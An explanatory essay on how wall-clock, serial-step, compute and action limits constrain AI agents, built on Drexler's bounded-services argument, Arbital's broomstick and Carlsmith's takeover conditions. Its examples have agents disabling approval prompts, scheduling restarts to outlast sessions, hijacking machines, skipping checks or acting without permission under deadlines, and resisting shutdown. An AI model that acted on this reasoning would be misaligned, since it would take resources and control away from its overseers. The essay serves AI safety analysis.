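# Time limits, step limits, compute limits and action limits on AI tasks: what each one rules out

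## What a limit on a task can count

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a loop. The model writes text, some of which is a command to a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The tool's output goes back into the model, and the model writes again. People who run agents usually limit this loop, for example to an hour, fifty turns, a fixed amount of text, or ten purchases.

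People set limits on AI tasks to control cost and to improve safety. More money, machines and time help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its task is, and a limit seems to remove either the opportunity or the motive. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". That phrase covers several limits, which rule out different things. A system can do far more work in an hour on fast hardware than on slow hardware, and a system limited to ten actions can still compute for a year before taking the first.

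### Four quantities

*Elapsed time* is the time from the start of a task to its end, and a limit on it is called a wall-clock limit. *Serial steps*, or *depth*, are the operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. For example, an agent asked to find and repair the fault that makes a web shop lose orders cannot write the repair before finding the fault, or test the repair before writing it. *Compute*, or *work*, is the total number of operations across all machines and all copies of the model. The *action count* is the number of times the system acts on the world outside its own computation, for instance by calling a tool, ordering from a supplier or messaging a customer.

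The most convenient unit of both depth and work for a language model is the token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains why output tokens are a fair measure of depth. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so one pass contains only a fixed amount of serial computation, however wide the layers are. The model can do more serial computation by writing tokens one after another, because each new pass takes in what the earlier passes wrote. The measure is still rough, because a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than a token from a small one, and reading takes compute too.

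Two tasks that take the same amount of work can differ enormously in depth. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others in a long chain. A pile of easy puzzles may take as many operations as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the pile. They call the pile "wide" and the hard puzzle "deep". They also note that depth can sometimes be avoided, because a problem that is serial in its general form may have a parallel shortcut in most practical cases, or a parallel method may reach an approximate answer that is good enough.

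Steps can be counted in more than one way once an agent delegates. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a main agent that sends out batches of sub-agents to do research, and they keep two totals of tool-call steps. Work is the total number of steps taken by all agents. Depth is the main agent's steps plus those of the longest-running sub-agent in each batch, since the main agent waits for the whole batch to return. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out a batch of three sub-agents that take 5, 8 and 40 steps. The work is 63 steps and the depth is 50. Adding seven sub-agents of 8 steps each to the same batch raises the work to 119 but leaves the depth at 50. The ratio of work to depth, which Wu and colleagues call the idealized speedup, rises from 1.26 to 2.38, though nothing finishes sooner. They warn that redundant sub-agents inflate this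 ratio.

The same depth count is already used as a limit. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calls it "critical steps" and describes training and testing the model under a limit on critical steps instead of total steps. The purpose was to teach the model to split work up. Because only the longest branch counts toward such a limit, adding shorter branches uses none of it, so a limit on serial steps alone encourages a model to make copies.

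### How time, depth and work constrain one another

Suppose a run lasts T seconds and uses n instances of a model in parallel, each taking s steps per second. A chain of dependent steps cannot go faster than one instance working without a pause, so depth is at most sT. Together, the instances do at most nsT steps of work.

The same facts give a minimum time for a known task. A task with work W and depth D takes at least max(W/(ns), D/s) seconds. The first term is the time needed to do all the work at the full rate ns, and the second is the time needed to run the longest chain of dependent steps.

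*The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974) shows that a real schedule can always come within a factor of two of the floor. The schedule arranges the W operations in D rounds, so that everything within a round can happen at the same time. If a round holds w operations, n processors finish it in w/n steps, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/n steps to each round, so the total is at most W/n + D(1 − 1/n) = D + (W − D)/n steps. Dividing by the speed s gives a time just under W/(ns) + D/s. The floor is the larger of these two terms, and their sum is at most twice the larger. The result assumes that every operation takes the same time, and it ignores the time spent moving data and communicating between processors.

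One instance that writes 100 tokens per second produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, which is both its total work and the maximum depth it can reach. In the same hour, 100 instances writing 1,000 tokens per second each produce 360 million tokens, but no chain of reasoning among them can be longer than 3.6 million tokens. The same one-hour limit now allows a thousand times as much work and ten times as much depth.

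Those speeds and numbers of copies were available in 2026. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), written for the chipmaker Cerebras, gives a speed of up to 750 output tokens per second for an OpenAI model on the company's chips. It says this is 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies just under 70 tokens per second for Fable 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced more than 1,000 tokens per second from a smaller coding model. Kimi offered up to 100 sub-agents per job with K2.5, and its *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a maximum of 300 for K2.6. The same page reports that the swarm cuts the critical steps in large searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5. That reduction is useful but far less than 300-fold, even though searching is about as easy to divide among agents as any task.

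Adding instances and making each one faster affect a task's completion time differently. Suppose a task needs 36 million tokens of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps is 360,000 tokens. One instance running at 100 tokens per second needs 100 hours. With 100 instances, the minimum time is one hour, and by Brent's theorem the task can be finished within two. With 1,000 instances, the minimum is still one hour, because the chain alone takes that long. With 100 instances running at 1,000 tokens per second, the minimum falls to six minutes.

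### What a cap on one quantity does to the other three

The table shows the most that each quantity can reach when the only limit is a cap on one of them.

| Cap | Elapsed time | Serial steps | Compute | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T seconds | T | sT | nsT | nsT |
| D serial steps | no ceiling | D | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| W operations | no ceiling | W | W | W |
| A actions | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | A |

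A wall-clock limit is the only one of the four that puts a ceiling on everything, but three of its ceilings contain s, and two of them contain n. Whoever sets the limit has to fix the hardware and the number of copies as well, or the ceilings mean little. (The ceiling on actions assumes that each action costs at least one step. In practice tools take time to answer, and the true figure is lower.)

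A cap on serial steps limits the depth of a task, meaning how long a chain of reasoning can be, but not how much work runs in parallel. A thousand independent searches run at once have the same depth as one. If a second rule limits each batch to n sub-agents, the total work by Wu and colleagues' count is at most n times the depth, so the two rules together limit compute.

A compute cap of W operations also limits depth and actions to at most W, since every step in a chain and every command to a tool uses at least one operation. It does not determine how long the task takes, because a system can sit idle for a month between two operations, or a thousand instances can use all W operations in seconds. If the agent's command starts a long calculation on someone else's server, those operations are part of the work by definition, but the software that enforces the cap may count only the tokens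 that the agent itself wrote.

An action cap does not limit thinking. A thousand copies of an AI could compute for a year before sending ten permitted messages, and the extra computation may well make those messages more effective. The cap also ignores the size of each action, so its effect depends on what counts as one action. For instance, when Wu and colleagues' main agent dispatches a whole batch of sub-agents, this adds only one step to the main agent's own count.

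A large experiment with coding agents shows that time, compute and actions can grow at very different rates in ordinary use. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents 354 programming tasks each, once with the ability to start sub-agents and once without, and kept the model, the prompt and the time budget the same. On LoopsBench, a set of 28 tasks that call for sustained work on large programs, sub-agents raised the average time OpenAI's Codex took per task by six per cent, from 17.7 minutes to 18.8. Compute rose to about four and a half times its previous level, from 11.45 million tokens to 51.65 million. Actions rose to about three and a half times theirs, from about 145 shell calls (commands to the operating system) to 506. Codex fully solved only one more task with sub-agents, seven instead of six.

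Parallel work usually did not save time either. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both ways, the parallel run was faster in 102, and at least a fifth faster in only 46. Brent's theorem assumes a good schedule and communication that takes no time, and these agents had neither. The formula nsT is best read as the most work that could be done in a given time, and current agents often fall well short of it. It is still the right number to use as a safety bound, because a later model with better coordination can come closer to it under the same limit.

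### Five behaviours, and what "rules out" means

Behaviour is instrumental when it helps with many different goals. Drexler repeats a list of five such subgoals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. A slightly different list is better for comparing limits, mainly because copying should be listed separately, since it lets the amount of work grow without increasing depth.

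The web-shop agent could do each of these. It *gains resources* if it rents a second server to run its tests. It *copies itself or delegates* if it starts twenty sub-agents to read twenty log files. It *stays in operation* if it schedules a job that restarts it when the session ends. It *avoids interference* if it switches off the approval prompt that holds up each change, or if it blocks an edit to its instructions. This category includes Bostrom's point about keeping goals intact. *Self-improvement* ranges from writing itself a faster search tool to training a better model to take over the job. Some of this is good work that nobody would object to, such as using sub-agents to read the logs. Safety researchers worry about the same behaviour on a larger scale or without permission.

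To say that a limit rules out one of these behaviours can mean three quite different things.

A limit can put a behaviour *out of reach*, meaning the system cannot complete it within the limit. This follows from arithmetic, whatever the system is trying to achieve. A programme of self-improvement that needs ten million tokens, each dependent on the one before, cannot finish in an hour at 1,000 tokens per second, however many copies work on it. But the guarantee may not hold if the numbers change. At 3,000 tokens per second, the same programme fits into the hour.

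Ruling out a behaviour can mean that it is still possible but *no longer worthwhile*. Drexler uses this sense in arguing that longer-term instrumental subgoals bring "no net benefit" to a task of bounded scope and duration, and would waste resources. To see when this is true, suppose the agent has L minutes left and more than enough useful work to fill them. Building a better tool takes c minutes, after which the agent works g times as fast. The tool is worth building if (L − c)g is greater than L, which means L must be greater than cg/(g − 1). For a tool that takes ten minutes to build and doubles the speed, the break-even point is 20 minutes, so it is worth building under a one-hour limit but not a 15-minute one. If faster hardware lets the agent build the tool in one minute, the break-even point falls to two minutes. A short task therefore removes the motive only for slow investments.

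This sense also relies on the system judging its own interest correctly. Li and colleagues reviewed the parallel runs by hand and found 804 instances of failed coordination. They attribute 154 of these to "fan-out budget exhaustion", a form of uneven delegation that leaves too few resources for the critical work. The agents in those runs delegated even though it was not worthwhile.

The weakest meaning is that the behaviour becomes *slower or more expensive*. An agent limited to one instance, with no time limit, still completes every part of the 36-million-token task above, but it takes 100 hours where a hundred instances would need one or two. The delay can be valuable if somebody is watching and can step in before the end, but then the protection comes from that person.

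### A limit on the run and a horizon in the goal

A time limit can also apply to either the run or the goal. A *limit on the run* means that the operator's software stops the agent after a set time, such as an hour, whatever the agent is doing. A *goal horizon* is part of the goal itself, and is the latest moment at which events can still affect whether the goal is met. If the web-shop agent's goal is that today's orders go through, its horizon is midnight, and what happens to the shop tomorrow has no bearing on the goal.

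Drexler's argument depends on the goal's horizon, meaning how far into the future the goal extends. In his account, the instrumental subgoals go with final goals "that concern the indefinite future", and a system that translates one sentence has no such goal, however intelligent it may be. A limit on the run does not limit the goal's horizon. An agent that must stop after an hour, but whose goal concerns the shop's sales next year, still has reason to spend part of the hour on things that outlast it, such as a scheduled job, a spare account, or a message that persuades someone to start it again. Conversely, an agent with no limit on its run but a goal that extends only to midnight is free to continue into the next day, but doing so would not advance its goal.

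An agent can also plan for a different limit from the one on its run by mistake. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Moonshot's coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes, its main agent handed 22 of the tool's commands to 20 sub-agents in a single batch and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline cut off the other 18. The main agent never assembled or tested the result, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The 40-minute limit was enforced, but it didn't affect the plan, because the agent planned around the time it assumed it had. A limit removes the motive for a behaviour only if the system knows about the limit and its goal also ends there. A limit that makes the behaviour impossible works even if neither condition is met.

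## Drexler's bounded AI services

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to be closer to an economy of services than to the single powerful agent with open-ended goals that many AI safety researchers then expected. One system would translate, another would design circuits, and others would build new systems on request. Each service would do a limited job, and together they could do whatever a general agent could. In a 2018 EA Global talk, he said AI systems already worked this way, doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

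Drexler's safety argument starts from two of Bostrom's theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that a wide range of final goals lead to the subgoals on Bostrom's list. Writers on AI risk usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that such a machine could equally have a tiny goal, and that tiny goals are not among those that lead to the dangerous subgoals.

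Orthogonality shows only that such systems are possible, not that we should expect a capable service to leave extra resources alone. Drexler gives two reasons to expect this, that the goal ends soon and that resources cost something, but he doesn't clearly separate them.

### A goal that ends soon

Drexler claims that longer-term instrumental subgoals bring no net benefit to a bounded task. This requires only that the goal have a horizon, measured in elapsed time. It doesn't require a limit on the run, the serial steps, the compute or the actions. Work that brings a net benefit before the horizon, such as spending ten minutes building a tool for a one-hour task, is still worthwhile.

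It also matters whether the goal ends at a set time or with an event. The goal of translating a sentence ends when the translation is delivered, however long that takes. If a better computer next year would allow a better translation, the task would still permit waiting for it. When Drexler writes of "bounded scope and duration", he assumes that somebody has fixed the duration.

Economists and decision theorists also call a utility function "bounded" when its value cannot exceed some maximum. That kind of bound doesn't limit how much work a system puts into a task. A chess machine that scores one for a win and zero otherwise has such a utility function, but it can still gain by raising its chance of winning from 99.9 per cent to 99.99 per cent.

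### A price on resources

Drexler's other reason is that developers optimize a service for a particular job, and optimizing a machine for one job usually makes it worse at others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. He expects the same of AI systems if the measure of success penalizes resource use. Knowledge and planning that don't help with the task use resources without improving the result, so optimization tends to remove them. He concludes that optimized components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

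Drexler suggests that developers could weight computation more heavily than its market price to shape the system. They could also penalize unintended effects that people care about. This would be close to a penalty on actions, but it would depend on the actions' consequences rather than their number. He expects competition to push in the same direction, since customers want results quickly and cheaply.

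A cap of 1,000 machine-hours gives a system no reason to leave any of those hours unused if it can make any use of them. A price per machine-hour discourages every hour that brings in less than it costs, including the first, but it sets no maximum, so a system will use a great many hours if the stakes are high enough. A price and a time horizon can each work without the other.

This mechanism removes only what is useless for the task. A service that plans software projects needs to be able to plan, and penalising computation will make its planning more efficient without removing it. Rare behaviour is also hard to remove this way. If a system does some off-task planning in one job out of a thousand, and this adds one per cent to the tokens used in that job, its average token use rises by only 0.001 per cent. A developer who can measure token use only to the nearest one per cent could not distinguish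 this system from one that does no off-task planning.

The expectation that efficient services would be narrow has also held up poorly. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Language models now translate, write code and plan journeys with the same weights, because developers found it economical to train one broad model for many jobs. The price of resources still affects how many tokens such a model uses on a translation, but it has not removed the model's other abilities.

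### What "bounded" refers to

Drexler rarely says which quantity he means by bounded time or bounded resources. The table pairs some of his phrases with the closest quantities.

| Wording in Drexler's report | Nearest quantity |
|---|---|
| "bounded time horizon" | the goal's horizon, which doesn't limit the run |
| "acceptably short time" | elapsed time |
| "training time" | elapsed time or compute, but only during development |
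| "execution cost" | compute |
| "model capacity" | the size of the model, which affects the compute per token |
| "given machine resources" | the number and speed of the machines |
| "scope of action" | which actions a system may take, but not how many |

None of these phrases refers to serial steps. Drexler's most complete formulation is in his argument that designing an AI system can itself be a bounded task, done with given machine resources and within an acceptably short time. Together, those two conditions limit time, steps, compute and actions.

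### Translating a novel under each limit

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A good translator needs to know about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, but it uses all of that knowledge to turn one text into another. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) says that even a translator far better than any human "would just be a translation app".

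Suppose a publisher sends such a system a novel whose translation is 120,000 tokens long. At 100 tokens per second, one instance needs 20 minutes to write a draft.

If a run is limited to one hour, a single instance can write three drafts. A hundred instances at 1,000 tokens per second can write 3,000, and the system can pick the best version of each chapter from them. If quality is all that counts, more machines and copies are useful for the whole hour. The limit rules out only projects that take longer, which might include training a better translation model.

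A cap of 120,000 serial steps lets one chain of work produce a full draft but leaves no steps for revising it. The cap doesn't stop a thousand copies from each writing a different draft, or the system from taking a month to finish.

A *compute cap of 360,000 tokens* allows three drafts, whether one machine writes them or a thousand do. Copies would finish sooner but couldn't produce more text, so the system no longer has a reason to make them for the sake of a better translation. It still has no reason to stop after one draft if a third would be slightly better.

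A system limited to one action can only deliver the finished translation. It cannot also rent a server, open an account or schedule its own restart, because each of these is another action. It could still compute for a year before delivering the translation.

The translator in the report is very close to this last case. Drexler models it as a function that takes in text, returns text and does nothing else in the world. Much of the example's safety therefore comes from a limit on actions, which "bounded resources" and "bounded times" don't mention. An agent with the same goal and budget that translated by searching the web, emailing the author and buying dictionaries would have many more ways to pursue the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

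### Minsky's chess machine

Drexler reports an example that tests the argument, from a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who was chairing his doctoral committee. In the report, Drexler recalls Minsky noting that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess can be served by the enormous subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives an earlier account, in which the resources of the universe become computers for a machine trying to play perfect chess. In that account, Minsky also gives a gentler example of an infant for whom the large task of learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

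Playing the best possible game of chess is a task with a very narrow subject and a definite end. But "best possible" sets no limit on computation, because more computation can keep improving the choice of move.

A near time horizon only partly limits the hardware a chess machine might gather. Without a clock, the machine can put off finishing the game while it gathers more. With two hours on the clock, it can use only what it can obtain and put to work in that time, but that could still be a lot. If ten minutes of effort would make the machine ten times as fast, it would get more computing done by making the effort whenever it had more than about 11 minutes in total, and with two hours it would get far more done.

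A price gives the machine a reason to stop. As an illustration, let V be the value of perfect play in dollars, and suppose that a machine using W machine-hours loses a fraction a/W of that value through imperfect moves. If each machine-hour costs p dollars, the machine does best by maximizing

V(1 − a/W) − pW,

which gives W = √(aV/p). With a equal to one machine-hour, a prize of $10,000 and a price of $1, the best amount is 100 machine-hours. A prize of $1 million raises it to 1,000, and so does cutting the price to one cent while the prize stays at $10,000. As the price approaches zero, the best amount grows without limit. A free allowance of 5,000 hours would simply be used up.

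The price also has to apply to every computer the AI system uses. If it covers only the computers the operator pays for, hijacked computers are free, and raising the price makes them more attractive. Drexler acknowledges that AI systems could acquire resources by theft or fraud as well as by selling useful services.

The example shows that one of Drexler's two statements of the argument is stronger than the other. When he discusses instrumental convergence, he says only that the task must be bounded in scope and duration. Minsky's chess machine can meet that condition by playing one game on a two-hour clock, and still gain by taking over every computer within reach. When he discusses optimization, he adds penalties for resource use and unintended effects. These would prevent the takeover if they were high enough and covered everything the machine uses.

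### An overseer that runs for years

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that many services could be naturally bounded but doubted that the system coordinating them would be. Something has to choose the services, assign them work and combine their results. Ngo argued that this overseer would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge of the world. It would probably also need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans.

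Limiting each task does not limit a project made up of many tasks. If an overseer runs one-hour services back to back for a year, passing the results of each to the next, each service can contribute a chain of up to 3.6 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per second. Together, the 8,760 services can produce a chain of 31.5 billion tokens. If each service also uses many copies, the project uses even more compute. Only a limit on the whole project restricts the total chain length and compute.

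Drexler's report contained a partial answer. It lists the coordinating jobs (consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, checking quality, making upgrades) and says that each is also bounded in scope and duration. Ngo expected Drexler to say that the overseer would consist of bounded services too. Ngo wrote that the real disagreement would then be over whether a system divided this way could compete with a unified one. He doubted it, because many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, for instance, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went.

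Splitting up the overseer's work shortens each job, but not the whole chain if each job passes information to the next. Drexler's 2015 report describes a more direct remedy, restarting a problem-solving system from a saved state so that it carries nothing forward from earlier tasks. This would keep a translator's jobs separate, but an overseer cannot work that way because it has to remember what it has already ordered.

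Ngo also expected businesses to take humans out of the loop. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep a human in the job, and the remaining system may get an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Drexler is more optimistic in his report about how often it would happen, arguing that strategic decisions depend more on quality than on speed, so people can take advice from AI and still make the final choice.

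The whole economy of services can grow very fast even if every service stays within its limits, because a limit on each task doesn't limit the number of tasks. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, described services optimized for bounded tasks such as translation and medical diagnosis. He wrote that automating AI research leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly beyond human abilities before any single general agent exists. Drexler accepts that an economy of bounded services would still tend toward more resources, better technology and greater intelligence. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and denies that they amount to a will.

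### Budgets in the later essays

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), published in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler describes large projects organized like human institutions. Some AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, other systems carry out the tasks, and others check the results. The systems that act have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". In 2019 he had relied partly on optimization to keep unneeded abilities out of a service. In the newer proposal, developers can make a service as capable as they like, and safety depends more on limits on what it may do and what resources it may use. This suits general-purpose language models much better, but someone now has to enforce those limits.

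Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, treats resource use both as something to cap and as something to minimize. It states in one sentence that completing an assignment "on time and budget" is not an open-ended objective and that optimization means minimizing resource consumption. A system that spends every token of its budget has still kept to the cap. Minimizing consumption gives it a reason to spend less, but this makes sense only alongside a standard that the result must meet, since doing nothing would otherwise use the fewest resources.

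Such a standard makes Minsky's machine much safer. Suppose it must keep the loss from imperfect moves to one per cent at the lowest cost. In the illustration above, that takes 100 machine-hours whether the prize is $10,000 or $1 million. A standard of perfection would remove this protection, because no finite amount of computing can meet it.

In *The Platform*, another essay in the series, Drexler considers asking an AI for grand schemes that would span decades and mobilize vast resources. He notes that producing such a scheme is "a bounded, episodic task", and that people will compare and discard most plans. A token budget can limit the writing of a plan to an afternoon, but it doesn't limit how much the plan proposes to acquire. If another system carries out the plan, that system needs its own limits.

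The 2025 essay also raises a problem for the claim that bounded tasks remove the motive for instrumental behaviour. Drexler argues that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. But he adds that language models learn from text written by people who value their own survival and pursue power, and that a model can reproduce those patterns when the context brings them out. He considers such patterns easier to change than an animal's basic drives. A model that copies them may resist being shut down during a ten-minute task even though it gains nothing by doing so.

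## A deadline in the goal: the broomstick, the coffee and the boxed agent

Drexler's claim about tasks of bounded duration relies on a deadline in the goal itself. The protection this deadline gives depends on what the system can do before it passes and what its actions cause afterward.

### A cauldron full by 1 pm

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. When he tries to destroy it, the broomstick repairs itself and makes more broomsticks that keep pouring. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the story to examine what makes a goal limited. In his version, on the page *Task (AI goal)* in the online reference work Arbital, Mickey also tells the broomstick to finish before 1 pm.

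Arbital defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited time and in a bounded part of space. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because more effort always produces more paperclips. Filling one cauldron by 1 pm looks like a task. The cauldron stands in one place, nothing after 1 pm counts, and the utility function has a maximum that seems easy to reach:

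U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full at 1 pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

An *expected-utility maximizer* chooses the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Since U is always 1 or 0, a plan's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron will be full enough. That probability never reaches 1, because the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory of filling the cauldron might be wrong. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, the principle in probability theory that no factual claim should be treated as completely certain.

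Suppose the broomstick fills the cauldron at noon and is then 99 per cent sure of success, and that each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. One more bucket makes it 99.5 per cent sure. After ten, the doubt is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would still reduce it. The broomstick therefore does best by pouring until 1 pm. The highest possible utility is 1, but no plan has an *expected* utility of 1, so there is always a slightly better plan that takes more effort.

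The deadline limits the flood only as well as a wall-clock limit would. One broomstick carrying a bucket a minute adds 60 buckets by 1 pm, and a hundred broomsticks, each ten times as fast, add 60,000.

A penalty on effort would make the broomstick stop pouring much sooner, just as it would stop Minsky's chess machine. If each bucket lowers utility by 0.0001, the broomstick stops after six extra buckets, because the seventh would raise the probability of success by only 0.00008.

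### Good enough, and after 1 pm

Arbital's alternative is a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a threshold, such as 0.95. Filling the cauldron once gives 0.99, so the broomstick can carry out that plan and stop. More laborious plans don't count as better, because the rule treats all acceptable plans alike.

A satisficer may stop, but the rule doesn't require it to. Flooding the workshop also gives an expected utility above 0.95, so that plan is acceptable. The plan the broomstick carries out depends on how it searches for plans, which the goal doesn't determine. A threshold can also create a need for resources. If the cauldron leaks so badly that one broomstick has only a 90 per cent chance of having it full at 1 pm, no plan using only one broomstick is acceptable, so the system has to find help.

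Arbital adds that the parts of a system need limits as well as the whole. A broomstick whose goal is met by one full cauldron could still contain a process that tries to improve its use of memory "as far as possible". In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers this a general obstacle, because more material and cognitive power is useful "in all sorts of places" within a system. Designers would presumably have to prevent the system from pursuing it in all of them.

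Neither rule restrains effects after 1 pm, because outcomes that are identical until then have the same utility. Suppose one plan has a 99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron and does no damage. Another diverts a reservoir, which raises the chance to 99.1 per cent but washes away the village at 2 pm. The maximizer chooses to divert the reservoir, and the satisficer could choose either plan. Arbital notes that even the satisficing broomstick could destroy the world after 1 pm, because nothing so far forbids excess impacts. The later damage would count only if there were a separate penalty on impact, like the one Drexler suggested for unintended effects.

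A deadline in one system's goal doesn't automatically pass to the systems it creates. If the broomstick makes a second broomstick at 12:30 in case the first breaks down, the second may keep pouring after 1 pm unless its own goal includes the deadline. The first broomstick gains nothing by including it.

### Five minutes to fetch a coffee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out conditions under which an AI would have reason to take over the world. One is a time horizon long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the AI to then use its new power to pursue its goal. If an AI has five minutes to fetch someone a coffee and cannot take over the world in that time, a takeover would not help it fetch the coffee.

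How long the horizon needs to be depends on how fast the AI can gain and use power. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience. He also expects people to give AI systems goals with fairly long horizons, such as making money over the next year. He is less convinced by the assumption, common in older arguments about AI risk, that an AI will care about the entire future.

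Carlsmith intends his framework to cover milder kinds of power-seeking too, and many of these take far less time. An office robot sent for the coffee might need ten seconds to reserve the lift for itself and shut everyone else out, which leaves nearly all of its five minutes to benefit. The robot therefore still has a good reason to take the lift, even though the deadline makes world conquest useless for fetching coffee.

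### When acquisition pays under a deadline

Suppose a job consists of W units of work and a system does r units per hour, so that the job takes W/r hours at the present rate. The system could first spend a hours acquiring resources, during which it makes no progress on the job, and then work k times as fast. The remaining time would be W/(kr) hours. This plan meets a deadline of T hours if

a + W/(kr) ≤ T.

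If W/r is no greater than T, the system can meet the deadline without acquiring anything, and extra resources are at most insurance. If W/r is greater than T, the system will miss the deadline unless it speeds up, so acquiring more resources helps.

Suppose a job would take a system 100 hours at its present speed. If the system first spends five hours gaining enough machines to work ten times as fast, it finishes in 5 + 10 = 15 hours. If it instead spends six minutes, or 0.1 hours, gaining enough to work 50 times as fast, it finishes in 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 hours.

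| Deadline | No acquisition (100 hours) | a = 5, k = 10 (15 hours) | a = 0.1, k = 50 (2.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | met | met | met |
| 60 hours | missed | met | met |
| 4 hours | missed | missed | met |
| 2 hours | missed | missed | missed |

With a deadline of 200 hours, the system can do the work without acquiring more resources. Shortening the deadline to 60 hours gives it a reason to acquire them. Shortening it again to four hours rules out the five-hour acquisition but not the six-minute one.

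A tighter deadline also requires a larger acquisition. Rearranging the inequality gives k ≥ (W/r)/(T − a). If acquisition takes five hours and the deadline is 60 hours, the system has to become only 1.8 times as fast, but if acquisition takes six minutes and the deadline is four hours, it has to become almost 26 times as fast. A deadline rules out every acquisition only if it is shorter than the fastest available acquisition takes, or leaves too little time afterwards for the speed-up to matter. The fastest acquisition is difficult to estimate, especially if each machine gained helps the system gain the next.

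Extra copies don't help if the job includes a series of steps that must be done in order and would take too long at the current speed to meet the deadline. The deadline then gives the system a reason to look for faster hardware instead.

Risk strengthens the effect of a tight deadline. Carlsmith points out that an AI unsure of success has to consider how bad failure would be and how much it would gain over the best harmless alternative. Suppose hijacking machines has a 20 per cent chance of working and otherwise leads the operator to shut the system down. With a 200-hour deadline, the harmless alternative is almost certain to succeed, so hijacking would be foolish. With a 60-hour deadline, the harmless alternative is certain to fail, so a system that cares only about finishing on time does better by hijacking.

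Deadlines can also give a system a reason to act without permission. Suppose the operator must approve new machines and takes two hours to answer. With a 60-hour deadline, the slower method still finishes in time, after 17 hours. With a four-hour deadline, the faster method succeeds only if the system doesn't wait for approval, because waiting brings its total to 4.1 hours. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes this conflict in language-model agents, where a strict time limit or step budget may leave too little capacity for all the required checks, so the agent must either fail the task or skip some of them. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests such agents for unsafe tendencies, includes time among its six kinds of pressure.

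These reasons arise when the system has more work than it can finish by the deadline. An operator can avoid creating them by setting a deadline that the system can meet with the resources it already has.

If a compute cap counts all the compute used, including whatever the system acquires, extra machines don't allow more work in total, but they still allow the work to finish sooner. Suppose the speed-up comes from running more machines of the same kind, and the cap is 110 machine-hours. The job takes 100 machine-hours whether one machine works for 100 hours or 50 machines work for two, and both methods of acquisition fit under the cap. A system like the broomstick therefore can't use extra machines to go on checking its success indefinitely, but a system with a deadline can still use them to gain speed, which is what matters for the deadline. If the cap counts only the operator's machines,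 acquired machines still allow more work in total.

### Staying in operation before and after the deadline

A deadline removes one reason for a system to stay in operation, but only once the deadline has passed. The benefit of staying in operation is the chance of success if the system continues, minus the chance if someone shuts it down now. At 12:30 pm, with the cauldron half full, the broomstick has perhaps a 99 per cent chance of success if it continues and none if it stops. At 1:01 pm, a minute after the deadline, the result is settled, so the difference is zero.

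Before the deadline, the benefit depends on how much useful work is left as well as how much time. Once the cauldron is full, switching off the maximizer reduces its chance of success only slightly. If the cauldron is still half empty at 12:55 and five minutes are enough to fill it, a shutdown reduces that chance as much as it would have at 12:30. A satisficer with a full cauldron has no reason to resist if its chance of success would stay above the threshold after a shutdown. If the cauldron is half empty, it has the same reason to resist as a maximizer.

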